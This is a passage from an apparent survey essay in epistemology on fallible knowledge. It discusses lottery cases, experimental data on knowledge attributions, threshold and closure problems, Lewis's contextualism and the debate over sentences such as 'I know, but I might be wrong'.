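Some philosophers had suggested that a belief based on long odds isn't knowledge because it isn't justified, but most participants thought it was justified. Others had suggested that it isn't knowledge because it leaves a chance of error, but most participants also saw a chance of error in the zebra stories and still said that Abigail knew. The gap between the stories remained when Friedman and Turri counted only the 100 people who had called the belief justified and accepted a chance of error.

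This is awkward for an infallibilist who cites the lottery to support her view. If people denied knowledge whenever they saw a possibility of error, far fewer should have granted it to Abigail at the zoo. The infallibilist can point out that the question about error came last and that participants could not go back, so some may have regretted saying "knows". That could explain the answers about zebras, but not why the answers about the ticket were so different from the start.

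Cohen's own explanation was that statistical reasons draw attention to the chance of error. The zebra stories are also evidence against this explanation, because the son says outright that the animal might be a painted mule. They are evidence, too, against the idea that people stop attributing knowledge as soon as somebody mentions painted mules.

Friedman and Turri think the answer lies in whether the evidence is about the particular case or about the population it comes from. In one of their later experiments, Luigi's electronic device puts the chance that his soil is of a certain kind at one in ten million, and he rightly concludes that it isn't. 48% of participants said that he knew this when the device had tested his own soil, compared with 27% when it had only listed a figure for soil in the region. They found similar gaps in stories about a spider plant (68% against 49%) and a beret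 (61% against 42%), but none in a story about an ancient bowl.

The differences do not follow the probabilities. The book on spider plants said only that such plants are 99% likely to contain a certain chemical, yet 49% of participants said that its reader knew his plant contained it. In another story, Ellen's lottery ticket had a one-in-ten-million chance of winning, and only 14% said that she knew it had lost. The comparison is rough because the stories differ, but far fewer people said that Ellen knew, even though her evidence was far stronger. News reports surely get a number wrong more often than once in ten million times, yet *Winners and Losers in the Folk Epistemology of Lotteries* (2014) reports that people who deny that someone knows from long odds alone that her ticket lost tend to say that she knows it if she heard it from a news report.

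Philosophers writing about lotteries usually rely on what sounds natural to them. Douven, in *Lotteries, Knowledge, and Rational Belief*, warns that the public often doesn't share their sense of this. Philosophers and the public do seem to agree about the basic lottery case. A fallibilist can therefore accept that Mira doesn't know her ticket will lose, and conclude that high probability isn't enough for knowledge, but must then say what else knowledge requires.

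Friedman and Turri suggest that people may want the fact itself to have caused the evidence, as the zebra caused Abigail's experience of seeing stripes. Saturday's departure can't have caused the timetable on the wall, but the railway's plans caused the timetable and will also cause the departure. Nothing similar connects the size of the lottery with the failure of Mira's ticket. This seems a promising way to distinguish the train from the lottery ticket. It doesn't help with the man who can't afford a safari, because what he seems to know still implies that he won't win a lottery.

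### How much justification is enough?

A condition on where evidence comes from does not determine how strong the evidence has to be. The American epistemologist Laurence BonJour argued in "The Myth of Knowledge" (2010) that fallibilists have no good answer to the question of how strong. If knowledge needs a justification of 0.95, why isn't 0.94 enough? Fred Dretske had asked this in 1981.

*The diachronic threshold problem* (Borges 2021) uses a bag of marbles to illustrate the difficulty. Liz puts in 98 black marbles and 2 red ones, takes one out without looking, and correctly believes that it is black. If the threshold for knowledge is 0.99, she doesn't have enough justification to know this. She would have had enough if one of the red marbles had been black, and it is hard to believe that one marble makes so much difference.

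Many people will reply that "know" is vague, like "bald". Some people are clearly bald, even though no single hair makes the difference. This fairly answers the question of where the line is, but BonJour's deeper question was why any line short of certainty should matter. Conclusive justification rules out error, so its value is easy to see. Below that level, each increase in justification only makes the belief a bit more likely to be true. BonJour could not see why one of these increases should turn mere belief into something much more valuable, and he called the supposed point where this happens a "magic" level.

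Hannon (2014), in *Fallibilism and the value of knowledge*, answers by asking what people use the concept of knowledge for. He thinks one of its central purposes is to pick out reliable informants. If someone at the station says that Mira knows when the train leaves, the other passengers can ask her and stop looking for a timetable. On this view, knowledge requires enough justification for people to reasonably stop inquiring. The pass mark in an exam is similar. Answers that earn 80% are only slightly better than those that earn 79%, but if the pass mark is 80%, that small difference decides whether a student passes.

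Climenhaga, in *A Cumulative Case Argument for Infallibilism*, objects that no fixed level short of certainty could always do this job. Suppose that someone's belief has a probability of 0.9 and that this is enough for knowledge. She can take a bet that wins her $1 if the belief is true and costs her $10 if it is false. On average she would lose ten cents:

0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $10 = −$0.10

So she shouldn't bet, and if a lot depended on the answer, she shouldn't stop inquiring either. If the threshold were 0.99, a loss of $100 would make the bet bad. Whatever the threshold is, high enough stakes make it unreasonable to rely on a belief that only just reaches it.

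One way out is to let the threshold rise with the stakes. Mira might then know when the train leaves because she is only going on a day trip, while a man who has read the same timetable doesn't know because he has a job interview in Leeds. Many philosophers find this hard to accept. *Why purists should be infallibilists* (Hannon 2018) argues that fallibilists need something like it, because nobody can consistently be both a fallibilist and a "purist", someone who holds that knowledge doesn't depend on practical matters. Infallibilists could make a similar move. *How to Be a Pragmatic Infallibilist* (Kim 2023) proposes that certainty varies with the practical situation, which might allow Mira to be certain enough on an ordinary Saturday.

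A fallibilist could also keep a fixed threshold and claim less for it. A pass mark is useful to employers even though some jobs need a better candidate, and it would be about as useful two marks higher. Saying that Mira knows could likewise tell people that her word is good enough for most purposes, and anyone with more at stake can check the departure board. This explains why the level matters even though its exact position is not special. But it gives up the idea that a person who knows something never has reason to look further. The example of the pilot who reads the fuel gauge after watching the crew fill the tanks suggests that fallibilists should give that idea up anyway.

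Borges argues that many infallibilists have a threshold problem of their own, because they agree that new evidence can destroy knowledge. This time Liz puts one red marble and one black marble in the bag. By chance, she then draws the red one 250 times in a row, looking at it and putting it back each time. She knew at the start what was in the bag, but by the end she surely no longer does.

Suppose Liz starts with odds of a million to one that the bag contains one marble of each colour rather than two red ones. By Bayes' rule, each red draw halves these odds. After 13 red draws they are about 122 to 1, and after 14 about 61 to 1. If knowledge requires a probability of 0.99, or odds of 99 to 1, she stops knowing at the fourteenth draw. It seems arbitrary that this draw matters so much more than the thirteenth. An infallibilist who says that Liz knew at the start and doesn't know at the end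 must also say that some draw made the difference. An infallibilist who says that she still knows after 250 red draws, or 10,000, lets her dismiss any evidence at all.

This shows that infallibilists of this kind can't always say where knowledge ends, but they can still say why it matters whether Liz has it. Some infallibilists avoid the argument by denying that Liz ever knew what was in the bag. Borges thinks only a convinced infallibilist would say this. BonJour is willing to accept that infallibilism has sceptical consequences, so the example is unlikely to trouble him.

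### Many small risks

A person can have excellent evidence for each of her beliefs and still be likely to have made a mistake somewhere. Suppose Mira has 69 beliefs, each with a probability of 0.99, and that none of them makes any of the others more or less likely. The probability that they are all true is:

0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.4998

So she is slightly more likely than not to be wrong about at least one of them. If each belief had a probability of 0.999, it would take 693 beliefs for the probability that all of them are true to fall below one half. With a higher threshold, it takes more beliefs for the problem to arise, but only a threshold of 1 removes it.

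This creates a conflict between three claims:

- People can know things that have a probability below 1.
- Nobody can know something that is more likely to be false than true.
- Closure holds, however many premises a deduction has.

If all 69 of Mira's beliefs are knowledge, then by closure she can come to know that they are all true by deducing it, even though, on her evidence, at least one of them is probably false.

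In 1965, David Makinson described an everyday version, now called the preface paradox. An author has checked and believes every claim in her book, but she writes in the preface that the book no doubt contains mistakes. Both her beliefs and her remark seem reasonable. The remark is about the main text, not itself, so it doesn't raise the puzzle about people who believe that one of their own beliefs is false.

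Climenhaga imagines a book of a thousand independent claims, each with a probability of 0.99. The probability that all of them are true is about one in 23,000. Suppose they are all true, and the author knows each one. If she deduces from them that the book contains no mistakes, closure implies that she knows this too. But it seems absurd that she could know it when she ought to be almost sure that it is false. Climenhaga grants that the claims in a real book usually support one another, but says that with enough claims, the probability that they are all true will still be as low as one likes.

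A universal fallibilist who doesn't think the author knows any of the claims in her book avoids the conflict about knowledge, but still has to explain how the author can reasonably believe all of them and also believe that one of them is false. Popper avoided this problem too, because he didn't think anyone was justified in believing a scientific theory.

### Giving up some closure

A fallibilist's most direct solution is to say that closure fails when there are many premises. Deductions from a single premise don't cause this problem, because whatever follows from a claim is at least as probable as the claim itself. Combining a few well-supported premises adds little risk. If Mira deduces her time of arrival from the time of departure and the length of the journey, the risk of error is at most the sum of two small risks. These risks can add up in longer deductions, and careful people do trust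 long arguments less than short ones. But this solution conflicts with most people's view that deduction is a perfectly safe way to extend what they know.

Holliday (2012), in *Knowing What Follows*, finds a tension between fallibilism and closure even when no risks accumulate. Dretske's zoo visitor illustrates it, because full closure would let her work out by reasoning alone that the zebra isn't a painted mule.

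Holliday examines the standard fallibilist theories and finds that each has at least one serious problem with closure. Some theories that keep closure imply that people can know facts about the world without ruling anything out. Some that reject it go too far, implying that a person could know that an animal is a zebra and is in a pen without knowing that it is in a pen. He traces these problems to the assumption that each claim has only one set of alternatives a person must rule out. On his "multipath" picture, there can be several. For example, a person can know that an animal is either a zebra or a lion either by ruling out the relevant alternatives to its being a zebra or by ruling out the relevant alternatives to its being a lion.

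Holliday recommends this picture to all fallibilists, but argues that they can solve all the problems only by accepting less than full closure. He shows that they can give up some closure in a disciplined way and still trust some deductions.

### Closure within a question

In *Knowledge from Probability* (2021), Goodman and Salow keep both closure and a threshold by making knowledge relative to a question. They imagine someone tossing a fair coin until it lands heads. If the threshold is 0.95 and the question is how many tosses this will take, an onlooker can know that it will take at most five, because the probability of that is 31/32, or about 0.97.

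Suppose ten people each do this with a different coin. For each coin, the onlooker can know that it will land heads within five tosses, but the probability that all ten will do so is only about 0.73. Goodman and Salow deny that she can combine her ten pieces of knowledge, because each one answers a different question. If the question is how long it will take for every coin to land heads, she can know only that it will take at most eight tosses. Within any one question, she also knows whatever follows from what she knows, and its probability always reaches the threshold.

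The theory also gives a good account of lotteries. If the question is which ticket will win, all the tickets are equally likely, so nobody can rule out Mira's. If the question is whether Mira's ticket will win, she can know that it won't. This might explain why people hesitate over whether they know a ticket will lose, and why the man who can't afford a safari seems to know something that implies he won't win a lottery.

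Goodman and Salow note a strange consequence of their basic theory. Suppose Alice has 999 tickets, a million other people have 1,000 each, and Bob has 1,001. If the question is who will win, the theory implies that someone can know that Alice will lose but cannot know that Bob will lose. They suggest an extra condition that would prevent this, but they say it is still urgent to explain what determines which question is relevant. Without that explanation, it is hard to tell what the book's author knows. She can presumably ask whether the whole book is correct, and she knows very little about that. But a theory of knowledge should also settle whether she still knows the individual claims while she is asking.

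Some fallibilists question the threshold instead. Duncan Pritchard and John Turri suggested that justification might not be a matter of probability. If so, the sums about Mira's 69 beliefs would not show that she doesn't know the conclusion. Friedman and Turri's results give this idea some support, since people's judgements about knowledge followed the odds poorly. But Climenhaga seems right to reply that, even if probability doesn't measure justification, the author should still be extremely confident that her book contains a mistake, and it still seems absurd to say that she knows it doesn't.

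### Climenhaga's case for infallibilism

Climenhaga draws a different conclusion from these difficulties, which is that people know only what is certain for them. By "certain" he means epistemic certainty, not a feeling of confidence. He lists eight claims about knowledge that he thinks are plausible and that infallibilism explains better than an ordinary theory with a fixed threshold:

1. Knowing something is different in kind from almost knowing it.
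2. Knowledge has a value that nothing short of knowledge has.
3. People in Gettier's cases lack knowledge.
4. What a person knows is part of her evidence.
5. If a person knows something, it is not possible, given what she has to go on, that it is false.
6. A person can reasonably act on what she knows.
7. A person who knows the answer to a question can reasonably stop inquiring into it.
8. A person can always extend her knowledge by competent deduction.

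If knowledge requires certainty, each of these is easy to explain. For example, if the author of the book were certain of every claim in it, each claim would have a probability of 1, and so would the claim that they are all true. The claim about evidence also leads quickly to infallibilism. If "the train leaves at 10:42" is part of Mira's evidence, its probability on her evidence must be 1, because any claim has a probability of 1 given itself. Climenhaga allows that a threshold that varies with the stakes would explain the first two claims and those about action and inquiry, but not the other four.

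He accepts for the sake of argument that, if infallibilism is true, people know only what is going on in their own minds and what they can see to be true by immediate intuition. They would not know what they had for breakfast or that they have hands. He suggests that people may say they know such things because they mistake good evidence for conclusive evidence, or because they are speaking loosely, as when someone says it is three o'clock at two minutes past.

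To explain why anyone should accept this consequence, he imagines that his best friend is on trial for murder. He is so sure of his friend's innocence that he would sooner believe any single witness was lying. But if four more witnesses came forward, the fingerprints matched and the friend confessed, he ought to change his mind. He argues that eight considerations together can similarly outweigh the conviction that people know they have hands.

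Climenhaga recognises that the analogy works only if the considerations are fairly independent. Five of them (those about evidence, possibility, action, inquiry and deduction) become plausible once we treat what is known as having a probability of 1. Perhaps people ordinarily do this, because ignoring very small risks saves time and usually does no harm. This single habit would then explain all five considerations, so together they would provide little more evidence than one of them alone.

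It is also unclear whether sceptical infallibilism preserves these claims. People find it plausible that they can act on what they know because they think they do it all the time, for instance when they catch trains. If Climenhaga is right, they almost never do. To show that people treat knowledge as evidence, he quotes philosophers and scientists who mention a person's "state of knowledge" or "what else you currently know" when they write about probability. They presumably had in mind things like measurements, almost none of which would count as knowledge on his view, so he keeps the claims by denying most of the examples that made them attractive.

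The claim about Gettier's cases has a similar weakness. Infallibilism does imply that Smith doesn't know that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. But it also implies that Smith wouldn't have known that Jones owned a Ford even if Jones had owned one, so it loses the contrast between the two situations that made the case interesting.

An infallibilist who isn't a sceptic can avoid these objections, but the problem of many premises comes back in another form. *Rational Inconsistency Against Infallibilism* describes a person who gets a hundred letters, each reporting a different death. A reliable informant then tells her that exactly one letter is mistaken, but not which one. The mistaken letter is the hundredth. Some philosophers think that she still knows what the other 99 letters told her. If everything she knows has a probability of 1 on her evidence, then so does the claim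 that those 99 are right and one of the hundred is wrong. The claim that the hundredth is wrong must then also have a probability of 1, although she has no more reason to suspect that letter than any other. To avoid this result, such an infallibilist has to say that the informant's remark destroyed her knowledge of what the 99 correct letters told her.

Climenhaga's argument does show that we can't dismiss infallibilism for its scepticism alone, without weighing fallibilism's problems too. Fallibilists also can't assume that their own view avoids scepticism. In *Skepticism, Fallibilism, and Rational Evaluation*, Hannon points out that people may often fail to meet even a standard below certainty. In his example, Irena reads several studies and concludes that the death penalty doesn't reduce the murder rate. She believes the evidence persuaded her, but psychological research suggests that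 her moral views probably affected which studies she found convincing. Hannon argues that many beliefs people reach by reasoning fall short of knowledge for this sort of reason, even by fallibilist standards. Unlike Climenhaga's view, though, his argument leaves intact most of what people know by looking around them.

### Losing knowledge by sharing evidence

Baltag, Gattinger and Gomes (2025) prove in *Virtual Group Knowledge and Group Belief in Topological Evidence Models* that two people can lose fallible knowledge by sharing all their evidence. In their model, a person knows something if she has true evidence that implies it and none of her other evidence contradicts that evidence. Some of her other evidence may be false.

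In their example, Charles is on trial for murdering his wife, Daisy. He is guilty of a crime if he killed her, and also if he only intended to. In fact, he intended to kill her and did.

| | He intended to kill her | He did not intend to |
|---|---|---|
| He killed her | Guilty (what happened) | Guilty |
| He did not kill her | Guilty | Innocent |

Alice, who leads the jury, has heard a colleague's true report that Charles had been asking about life insurance, which is evidence that he intended to kill Daisy. She has also heard a false alibi from a friend of his, which implies that he didn't kill Daisy but is compatible with his having intended to, so Alice still knows that he is guilty. Bob, the detective, has a true statement from a drunken witness who saw the murder. He also has forged love letters suggesting that Charles never meant Daisy any harm. The letters are compatible with Charles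 having killed her, so Bob also knows that Charles is guilty.

The alibi contradicts the witness, and the letters contradict the colleague. The alibi and the letters are compatible, and together they imply that Charles is innocent. If Alice and Bob share all this evidence, neither has any evidence of his guilt that the rest doesn't contradict. In the model, they no longer know, or even believe, that he is guilty.

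The model does not weigh one piece of evidence against another, and a real jury might trust the colleague more than the letters. But the result doesn't depend on an unusual idea of knowledge. Harman had already argued that misleading evidence can take away what a single person knows, and here each person supplies the evidence that misleads the other. The model also includes infallible knowledge, which sharing evidence never reduces.

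Earlier work had treated a group's knowledge as the sum of what its members know, so adding members could never reduce it. Baltag and colleagues think this makes sense only if people can tell exactly which of their beliefs are knowledge. If Alice and Bob could exchange only their true evidence, they would both still know that Charles is guilty. But Alice believes the friend who gave the alibi as readily as the colleague who told the truth, so she can't single out the true report to pass on.

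## "I know, but I might be wrong" (1996 to 2026)

Suppose that Alice, before she hears Bob's evidence, says, "I know that Charles is guilty, but I might be wrong." If fallible knowledge exists, her remark seems modest and accurate, yet to many people it sounds like a contradiction. The American philosopher David Lewis centred a case against fallibilism about knowledge on that impression.

### Lewis's complaint

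Lewis (1996), in *Elusive knowledge*, wrote that to speak of knowledge despite uneliminated possibilities of error "just sounds contradictory". He thought it absurd to deny that people know a lot, such as what penguins eat. But if knowledge requires ruling out every possibility of error, a sceptic can always find one that nobody has ruled out, such as a drug in the tap water. So we seem to have to choose between fallibilism and scepticism, both of which Lewis thought mad. If forced, he would choose fallibilism as "the less intrusive madness", but he hoped to avoid the choice.

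To avoid this problem, he proposed a new definition of knowledge. A person knows something if and only if her evidence eliminates every possibility in which it is false, "except for those possibilities that we are properly ignoring". Her evidence eliminates a possibility if her experiences and memories would have been different in it. If the timetable had listed 10:50 and Mira had read it correctly, she would have had a different experience, so her evidence eliminates that possibility, but it doesn't eliminate the possibility that the railway changed the time overnight. She knows when her train leaves only if the people discussing her can properly ignore that second possibility.

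Lewis pointed out that "every" often works like this. Someone who says that every glass is empty, so it's time for another round, isn't talking about all the glasses in the world. Reading "every" this way lets Lewis say, as infallibilists do, that knowledge leaves no possibility of error, while allowing that people know ordinary things. Mira's belief is still fallible in the usual sense, because her evidence doesn't entail that the train leaves at 10:42.

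Much depends on what people may properly ignore. Lewis gives several rules:

- *Actuality.* Nobody may ignore what is actually the case. If the train really leaves at 10:47, Mira's evidence would have to eliminate that possibility, and it doesn't. This makes knowledge factive.
- *Belief.* Nobody may ignore a possibility that the person believes, or ought to believe, to a high enough degree. A lower degree is enough when a mistake would be disastrous. Even so, a jury can normally ignore the possibility that a well-trained dog fired the fatal shot, but not if the victim's mortal enemy was the world's greatest dog trainer.
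- *Resemblance.* If people may not ignore one possibility, they may not ignore another that strikingly resembles it. Suppose a man looks at a stopped clock that says 4:39, and it happens to be 4:39. He doesn't know the time, because he could have looked at the same clock at 4:22, and that possibility is too much like what happened. Lewis uses the same rule to explain why nobody knows that a lottery ticket will lose.
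- *Permissions.* People may usually assume that perception, memory and testimony are working properly, that a sample is representative, and that the best explanation is the true one. They may also usually ignore what everyone around them ignores.
- *Attention.* If people are attending to a possibility, they aren't ignoring it, so they can't be properly ignoring it.

The rule about attention explains why sceptical arguments are so persuasive. Once a sceptic mentions a deceiving demon, his listeners are no longer ignoring it, and they can't truly say that Mira knows when her train leaves. They can truly say it again once they return to ordinary conversation and forget the demon. The rule concerns what the speakers ignore, rather than what Mira ignores. Two detectives can truly say that a suspect knew about a blackmail plot, even if the suspect is a professional sceptic who never ignores anything.

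Lewis answers Kripke's paradox about dogmatism in a similar way. If Mira sees 10:47 on the departure board, she starts to attend to the possibility that she is wrong, and so she loses the knowledge that seemed to entitle her to disregard the board.

His theory has some odd results. It implies that an inventive person who keeps thinking of far-fetched possibilities "would have known more, had he been less imaginative". It also implies that everyone knows every necessary truth, since there are no possibilities in which it is false. Nadia would therefore have known that 17 × 24 = 408 whatever Owen had told her, although Lewis adds that people may fail to recognise such a truth in an unfamiliar form.

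Lewis also foresaw that a "contented fallibilist" would want to change his definition so that it excluded possibilities that people *could* properly have ignored. A sceptic could then no longer destroy anyone's knowledge just by mentioning a demon. Lewis admitted that he could not refute this proposal. He had designed the rule about attention to explain why the sceptic's argument seems irresistible, and someone who finds the argument easy to resist does not need the rule.

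Lewis thought that some knowledge is better than other knowledge. If he looked round his study without seeing his cat, Possum, he could usually say that he knew Possum wasn't there. But he would know it better if he had also checked the closed drawers, because he would be ignoring fewer possibilities. He credited Stephen Hetherington with help on this point. In *Concessive knowledge-attributions*, Hetherington (2013) uses the idea that knowledge comes in grades to defend fallibilism against Lewis's complaint.

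If Lewis is right, nobody can truly say "I know, but I might be wrong," because the second half draws attention to possibilities that people must ignore for the first half to be true. He noticed that this makes his theory hard to state. He had said that people know a lot, that knowledge is infallible, and that there are always uneliminated possibilities of error. He replied that he had claimed all three, "But not all at once!"

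### Four accounts of "possible"

Philosophers now call such sentences *concessive knowledge attributions*, a term Patrick Rysiew introduced in 2001. They have the form "S knows that *p*, but it is possible that *q*", where *q* obviously implies that *p* is false. Dodd (2010) writes in *Confusion about concessive knowledge attributions* that everyone agrees these sentences typically sound wrong, but that philosophers have used this to argue both for fallibilism and for infallibilism.

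Jason Stanley answered Lewis in 2005. Three rival answers come from Dougherty and Rysiew, in *Clarity about Concessive Knowledge Attributions*, from Worsnip (2015), in *Possibly False Knowledge*, and from Davis (2023), in *Epistemic Possibility, Concessive Knowledge Attributions, and Fallibilism*. All of them think that people can know things on evidence that doesn't entail them. They disagree mainly about what "possible" and "might" mean in these sentences:

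| | What "It might not leave at 10:42" means | "I know that it leaves at 10:42, but it might not" |
|---|---|---|
| Stanley | Nothing the speaker knows rules it out | False in almost every case |
| Dougherty and Rysiew | The speaker's evidence doesn't rule it out | Often true, but usually misleading |
| Worsnip | The conversation so far leaves it open | False whenever anyone says it |
| Davis | It isn't certain that the train leaves at 10:42 | A contradiction |

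On Stanley's account, if Mira knows that the train leaves at 10:42, then something she knows rules out its leaving at any other time, so she would be wrong to add that it might not leave at 10:42. Fallibilists need only say that her *evidence* doesn't entail that the train leaves at 10:42, which is still true when she knows that it does. On this account, the sentence that Lewis found so odd is false, but it doesn't state fallibilism.

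Dougherty and Rysiew think "I know, but I might be wrong" does state fallibilism and is often true. In their view, something is possible for a person if her evidence doesn't entail that it is false or, more exactly, if it has a probability above zero on her evidence. They allow that the evidence itself may be uncertain. A witness who sees a green cab on a dark, hazy night may be only 85% confident that it was green, so it is still possible for him that it was yellow.

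They say the sentence sounds odd because of what people suggest when they mention a possibility. Hardly anything has a probability of exactly zero, so there is usually no point in mentioning that something is possible. If Mira says that her train might not leave at 10:42, her listeners will assume that she has a particular reason to doubt it. If she also says that she knows it will, she gives them conflicting information about how confident she is. But there is no conflict when, for example, someone watching a match says that she knows her team will lose but will keep watching just in case.

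Dodd objected that people can normally remove an unwanted suggestion by saying more. In a letter of recommendation, praise for an applicant's handwriting suggests that he isn't much of a philosopher. But it isn't odd to write that he has wonderful handwriting and is a very talented philosopher. If "it might not" only suggests that Mira doesn't know, it should be just as easy for her to add that she does know.

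Dougherty and Rysiew reply that the two cases work differently. The letter suggests that the applicant is a poor philosopher because it doesn't mention his philosophy, so any praise of his philosophy removes that suggestion. Mira suggests that she has doubts by mentioning a chance of error. If she then claims to know, the listener still wonders why she mentioned it.

### Can the speaker take the suggestion back?

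Stoutenburg's *Concessive Knowledge Attributions Cannot Be Explained Pragmatically* develops an objection like Dodd's. A person who says "I don't like Zeke" suggests that she dislikes him, but she can easily explain that she only meant she has no strong feelings about him. Stoutenburg tries the same with a speaker who says that she knows her car is in the library's car park but that a thief might have taken it by now. If the speaker adds that she really does know the car is still there, the contradiction sounds worse. Stoutenburg concludes that the contradiction is not merely suggested.

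This is good evidence that the oddness is hard to remove, but the test isn't quite fair. The speaker repeats one half of the conflicting message when she insists that she knows, and Dougherty and Rysiew would expect that to make the oddness worse. She could instead explain the other half by saying, "I know that my car is in the library lot. I haven't been back to check, and cars do get stolen, but I have no reason to think that anyone has taken mine." That sounds much better, although it doesn't prove that she knows.

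Other fallibilists have tried to say which chances of error people can admit to. Fantl and McGrath, in *Advice for fallibilists*, hold that a person can know something even if there is a chance, for her, that it is false. They think that saying someone knows something suggests that any such chance is too small to matter in practice. Jessica Brown similarly holds that claiming to know something signals that people can ignore very unlikely errors. In her example, two people are waiting for a friend at a theatre, and one says she knows he will be on time. Brown thinks she can keep saying so while admitting that aliens might have abducted him.

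Stoutenburg replies with a dilemma. If the speaker really thinks that something may have happened to the friend, for instance that his bookmaker may have kidnapped him over a debt, she can't consistently say that she knows he will be on time. If she doesn't take the possibility seriously, she isn't conceding anything. It is as if she had said that Bigfoot might have thrown him off a bridge, or that he might be late because he has just proved that 1 = 0.

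The dilemma leaves out the case that interests Brown, and Fantl and McGrath, in which the speaker accepts that there is a real chance of error but thinks it is negligible. A careful driver may accept that her brakes could fail on the way home without taking this as a reason to walk. Stoutenburg may be right that she wouldn't naturally say, "I know I'll get home, but my brakes might fail," but the question was whether this could be true if she said it.

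Even if all these sentences are contradictory, it doesn't follow that knowledge requires evidence that excludes error. That conclusion also requires that "possible" in the sentences mean "not excluded by the evidence", and Stanley denies this. Stoutenburg sets Stanley's view aside because he is arguing against the idea that the sentences are true but misleading. His argument therefore counts against Dougherty and Rysiew much more than against fallibilism about knowledge.

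### "I think I know"

Worsnip agrees with Stanley that concessive knowledge attributions are false, but he doesn't think Stanley's explanation is right. He points out that people can comfortably say, "I think I know that it is 6pm, but my clock could be broken, so it's possible that it isn't." If "it's possible that it isn't" implied "I don't know that it is", this would amount to saying, "I think I know that it is 6pm, but I don't know that it is", which sounds terrible.

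The word "know" doesn't seem to be essential to the problem either. "It's 6pm, but it might not be" sounds just as bad as "I know it's 6pm, but it might not be." Nobody concludes that something can only be possible if it is actually true. Worsnip therefore thinks we shouldn't be quick to conclude from the sentence with "know" that something can only be possible if the speaker doesn't know otherwise. (Stanley's side can reply that people should assert only what they know. On that view, someone who says "It's 6pm" presents herself as knowing it, and so can't go on to say that it might not be.)

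Worsnip's own explanation is that assertions change which situations count as possible. When Mira says "I know that my train leaves at 10:42," she asks her listeners to consider only situations in which she knows this. Knowledge is factive, so the train leaves at 10:42 in all of them, and saying that it might not is false. If she says only that she *thinks* she knows, the remaining situations include some in which she is wrong.

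It makes no difference which half she says first. Worsnip compares this with describing a table. In an ordinary conversation, it may be true to say that a table is flat, and also true to say that its surface has little kinks. But saying both together sounds wrong in either order, because mentioning the kinks raises the standard for being flat.

Worsnip's account also covers speakers who keep a secret. A conjuror with the jack of hearts behind his back can say that it might be in his left hand or might be in his right, and that only he knows which. A professor who has already set an examination can tell her students that Descartes' cogito may or may not be on it. Both know the answer, so on Stanley's account both say something false, but on Worsnip's account both speak truly because they haven't told their listeners the answer.

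Worsnip argues from the sentences with "I think I know" that someone can know something that is, for her, possibly false. A scientist says that she thinks she knows what causes electromagnetic radiation, but that a future scientist may show that she was wrong. This makes sense only if the possibility of error leaves it open that she does know. If she does, then what she knows is possibly false for her, though not actually false, since Worsnip accepts that knowledge is factive. He thinks she could truly say "I know this" or truly say "This might be wrong", as long as she didn't combine them.

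### Marushak's objection

Marushak, in *Fallibilism and Consequence*, thinks Worsnip is right about how the sentences sound but that his conclusion doesn't follow. Worsnip shows that a person can accept that she might be wrong without having to accept that she doesn't know. He infers that a person who knows something might still be wrong about it. The inference is valid in ordinary logic, because if knowing something ruled out the possibility of error, that possibility would rule out knowing it. But some logicians think words like "might" need a different logic.

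One such logic, from Seth Yalcin, concerns what a person can accept when her information leaves several situations open. She can accept "It might be raining" if it is raining in at least one of those situations. She can accept an ordinary statement without "might" only if it is true in all of them. One statement entails another if any information that allows a person to accept the first also allows her to accept the second.

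Suppose Mira's information leaves two situations open. In the first, the train leaves at 10:42 and she knows it. In the second, it leaves at 10:47. She can accept that the train might not leave at 10:42, because in the second it doesn't, but she can't accept "I don't know that it leaves at 10:42", because in the first she does know. This is why "I think I know, but I might be wrong" sounds fine.

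Now suppose that her information allows her to accept "I know that it leaves at 10:42." The situation with the 10:47 departure must have gone, and so must every other situation in which the train doesn't leave at 10:42. She then has to accept that it is not possible that it leaves at another time. With K*p* for "she knows that *p*" and ◇ for "possibly", the result is:

◇¬*p* does not entail ¬K*p*: from the fact that she might be wrong, it doesn't follow that she doesn't know.

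K*p* entails ¬◇¬*p*: from the fact that she knows, it does follow that she can't be wrong.

On this logic, Worsnip's examples make sense but nobody has possibly false knowledge. Marushak uses a similar logic against the sceptic in *Nonclassical Logic and Skepticism*. The sceptic argues that knowledge excludes the possibility of error, that error is possible, and that we therefore lack knowledge. Marushak can accept both premises and reject the conclusion. This is a serious drawback, because it means that one of the most familiar patterns of reasoning, "if A then not B; but B; so not A", fails here when B contains "possible". But his objection to Worsnip requires only that the correctness of Yalcin's logic be undecided, and it is still undecided.

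Marushak also questions why fallibilists became involved in a dispute about "might". They say that knowledge is compatible with the possibility of error, but they needn't use "possibility" to mean what English speakers mean by "might". He thinks philosophers have to decide which kind of possibility matters by thinking about knowledge rather than by listing sentences that sound odd.

### Contradictory, but no threat to fallible grounds

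Davis returns to the simplest explanation of why concessive knowledge attributions sound odd, arguing that "possible" has a meaning on which they are contradictory in any context. In his view, what a person knows has to be certain for her, so she contradicts herself if she adds that it might be false. He rejects Dougherty and Rysiew's explanation that the attributions suggest something false, and Worsnip's that one half of the sentence changes what the other half means.

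Davis still calls himself a fallibilist, because he thinks a person can know something on a basis that doesn't entail it. But he rejects the further idea that something can be known and yet uncertain. He also denies that "It's 6pm, but it might not be" goes wrong in the same way as the sentence with "know". He thinks its problem is probably that it breaks a rule about what people should assert.

If Davis is right that knowledge has strict conditions, we would expect people to say "I know" less often than they do. He compares "know" with words for times, which have exact meanings but which people use more or less strictly depending on the occasion. This might also help explain Worsnip's "I think I know", if people who say it are already using "know" loosely. Jonathan Kvanvig (2024), in *Skepticism and Fallibilism*, has a related explanation of why fallible knowledge sounds wrong. He says knowledge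 never reaches the ideal of a person having full control over the possibility of error, but comes close enough that people talk as if it did.

### What ordinary speakers accept

Most of this debate relies on how the sentences sound to philosophers, but Friedman and Turri's results provide some evidence about other people. In their zoo story, 78% of participants said that Abigail knew the animal was a zebra, and 71% said there was some chance that it was a painted mule, so at least 49% must have said both.

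This suggests that many people see no conflict between knowledge and some kind of chance of error. But they answered two separate questions, and nobody asked them whether they accepted "She knows that it's a zebra, but it might be a mule." All four accounts can explain the result. Worsnip, for instance, would expect people to accept each half on its own and reject the combination. Stanley could say that the question about "any chance at all" made people think about Abigail's evidence rather than what she knew.

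Knobe and Yalcin (2014), in *Epistemic modals and context*, tested another assumption about "might", held by several philosophers, that people will call "It might be raining" true only if rain is compatible with what *they themselves* know, even when someone else said it. The results counted against this. A listener who can see that it is dry outside won't necessarily say that a speaker in a windowless room spoke falsely. The results don't settle whether speakers' claims depend on what the speakers know or on what evidence they have.

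### What evidence leaves open and what knowledge leaves open

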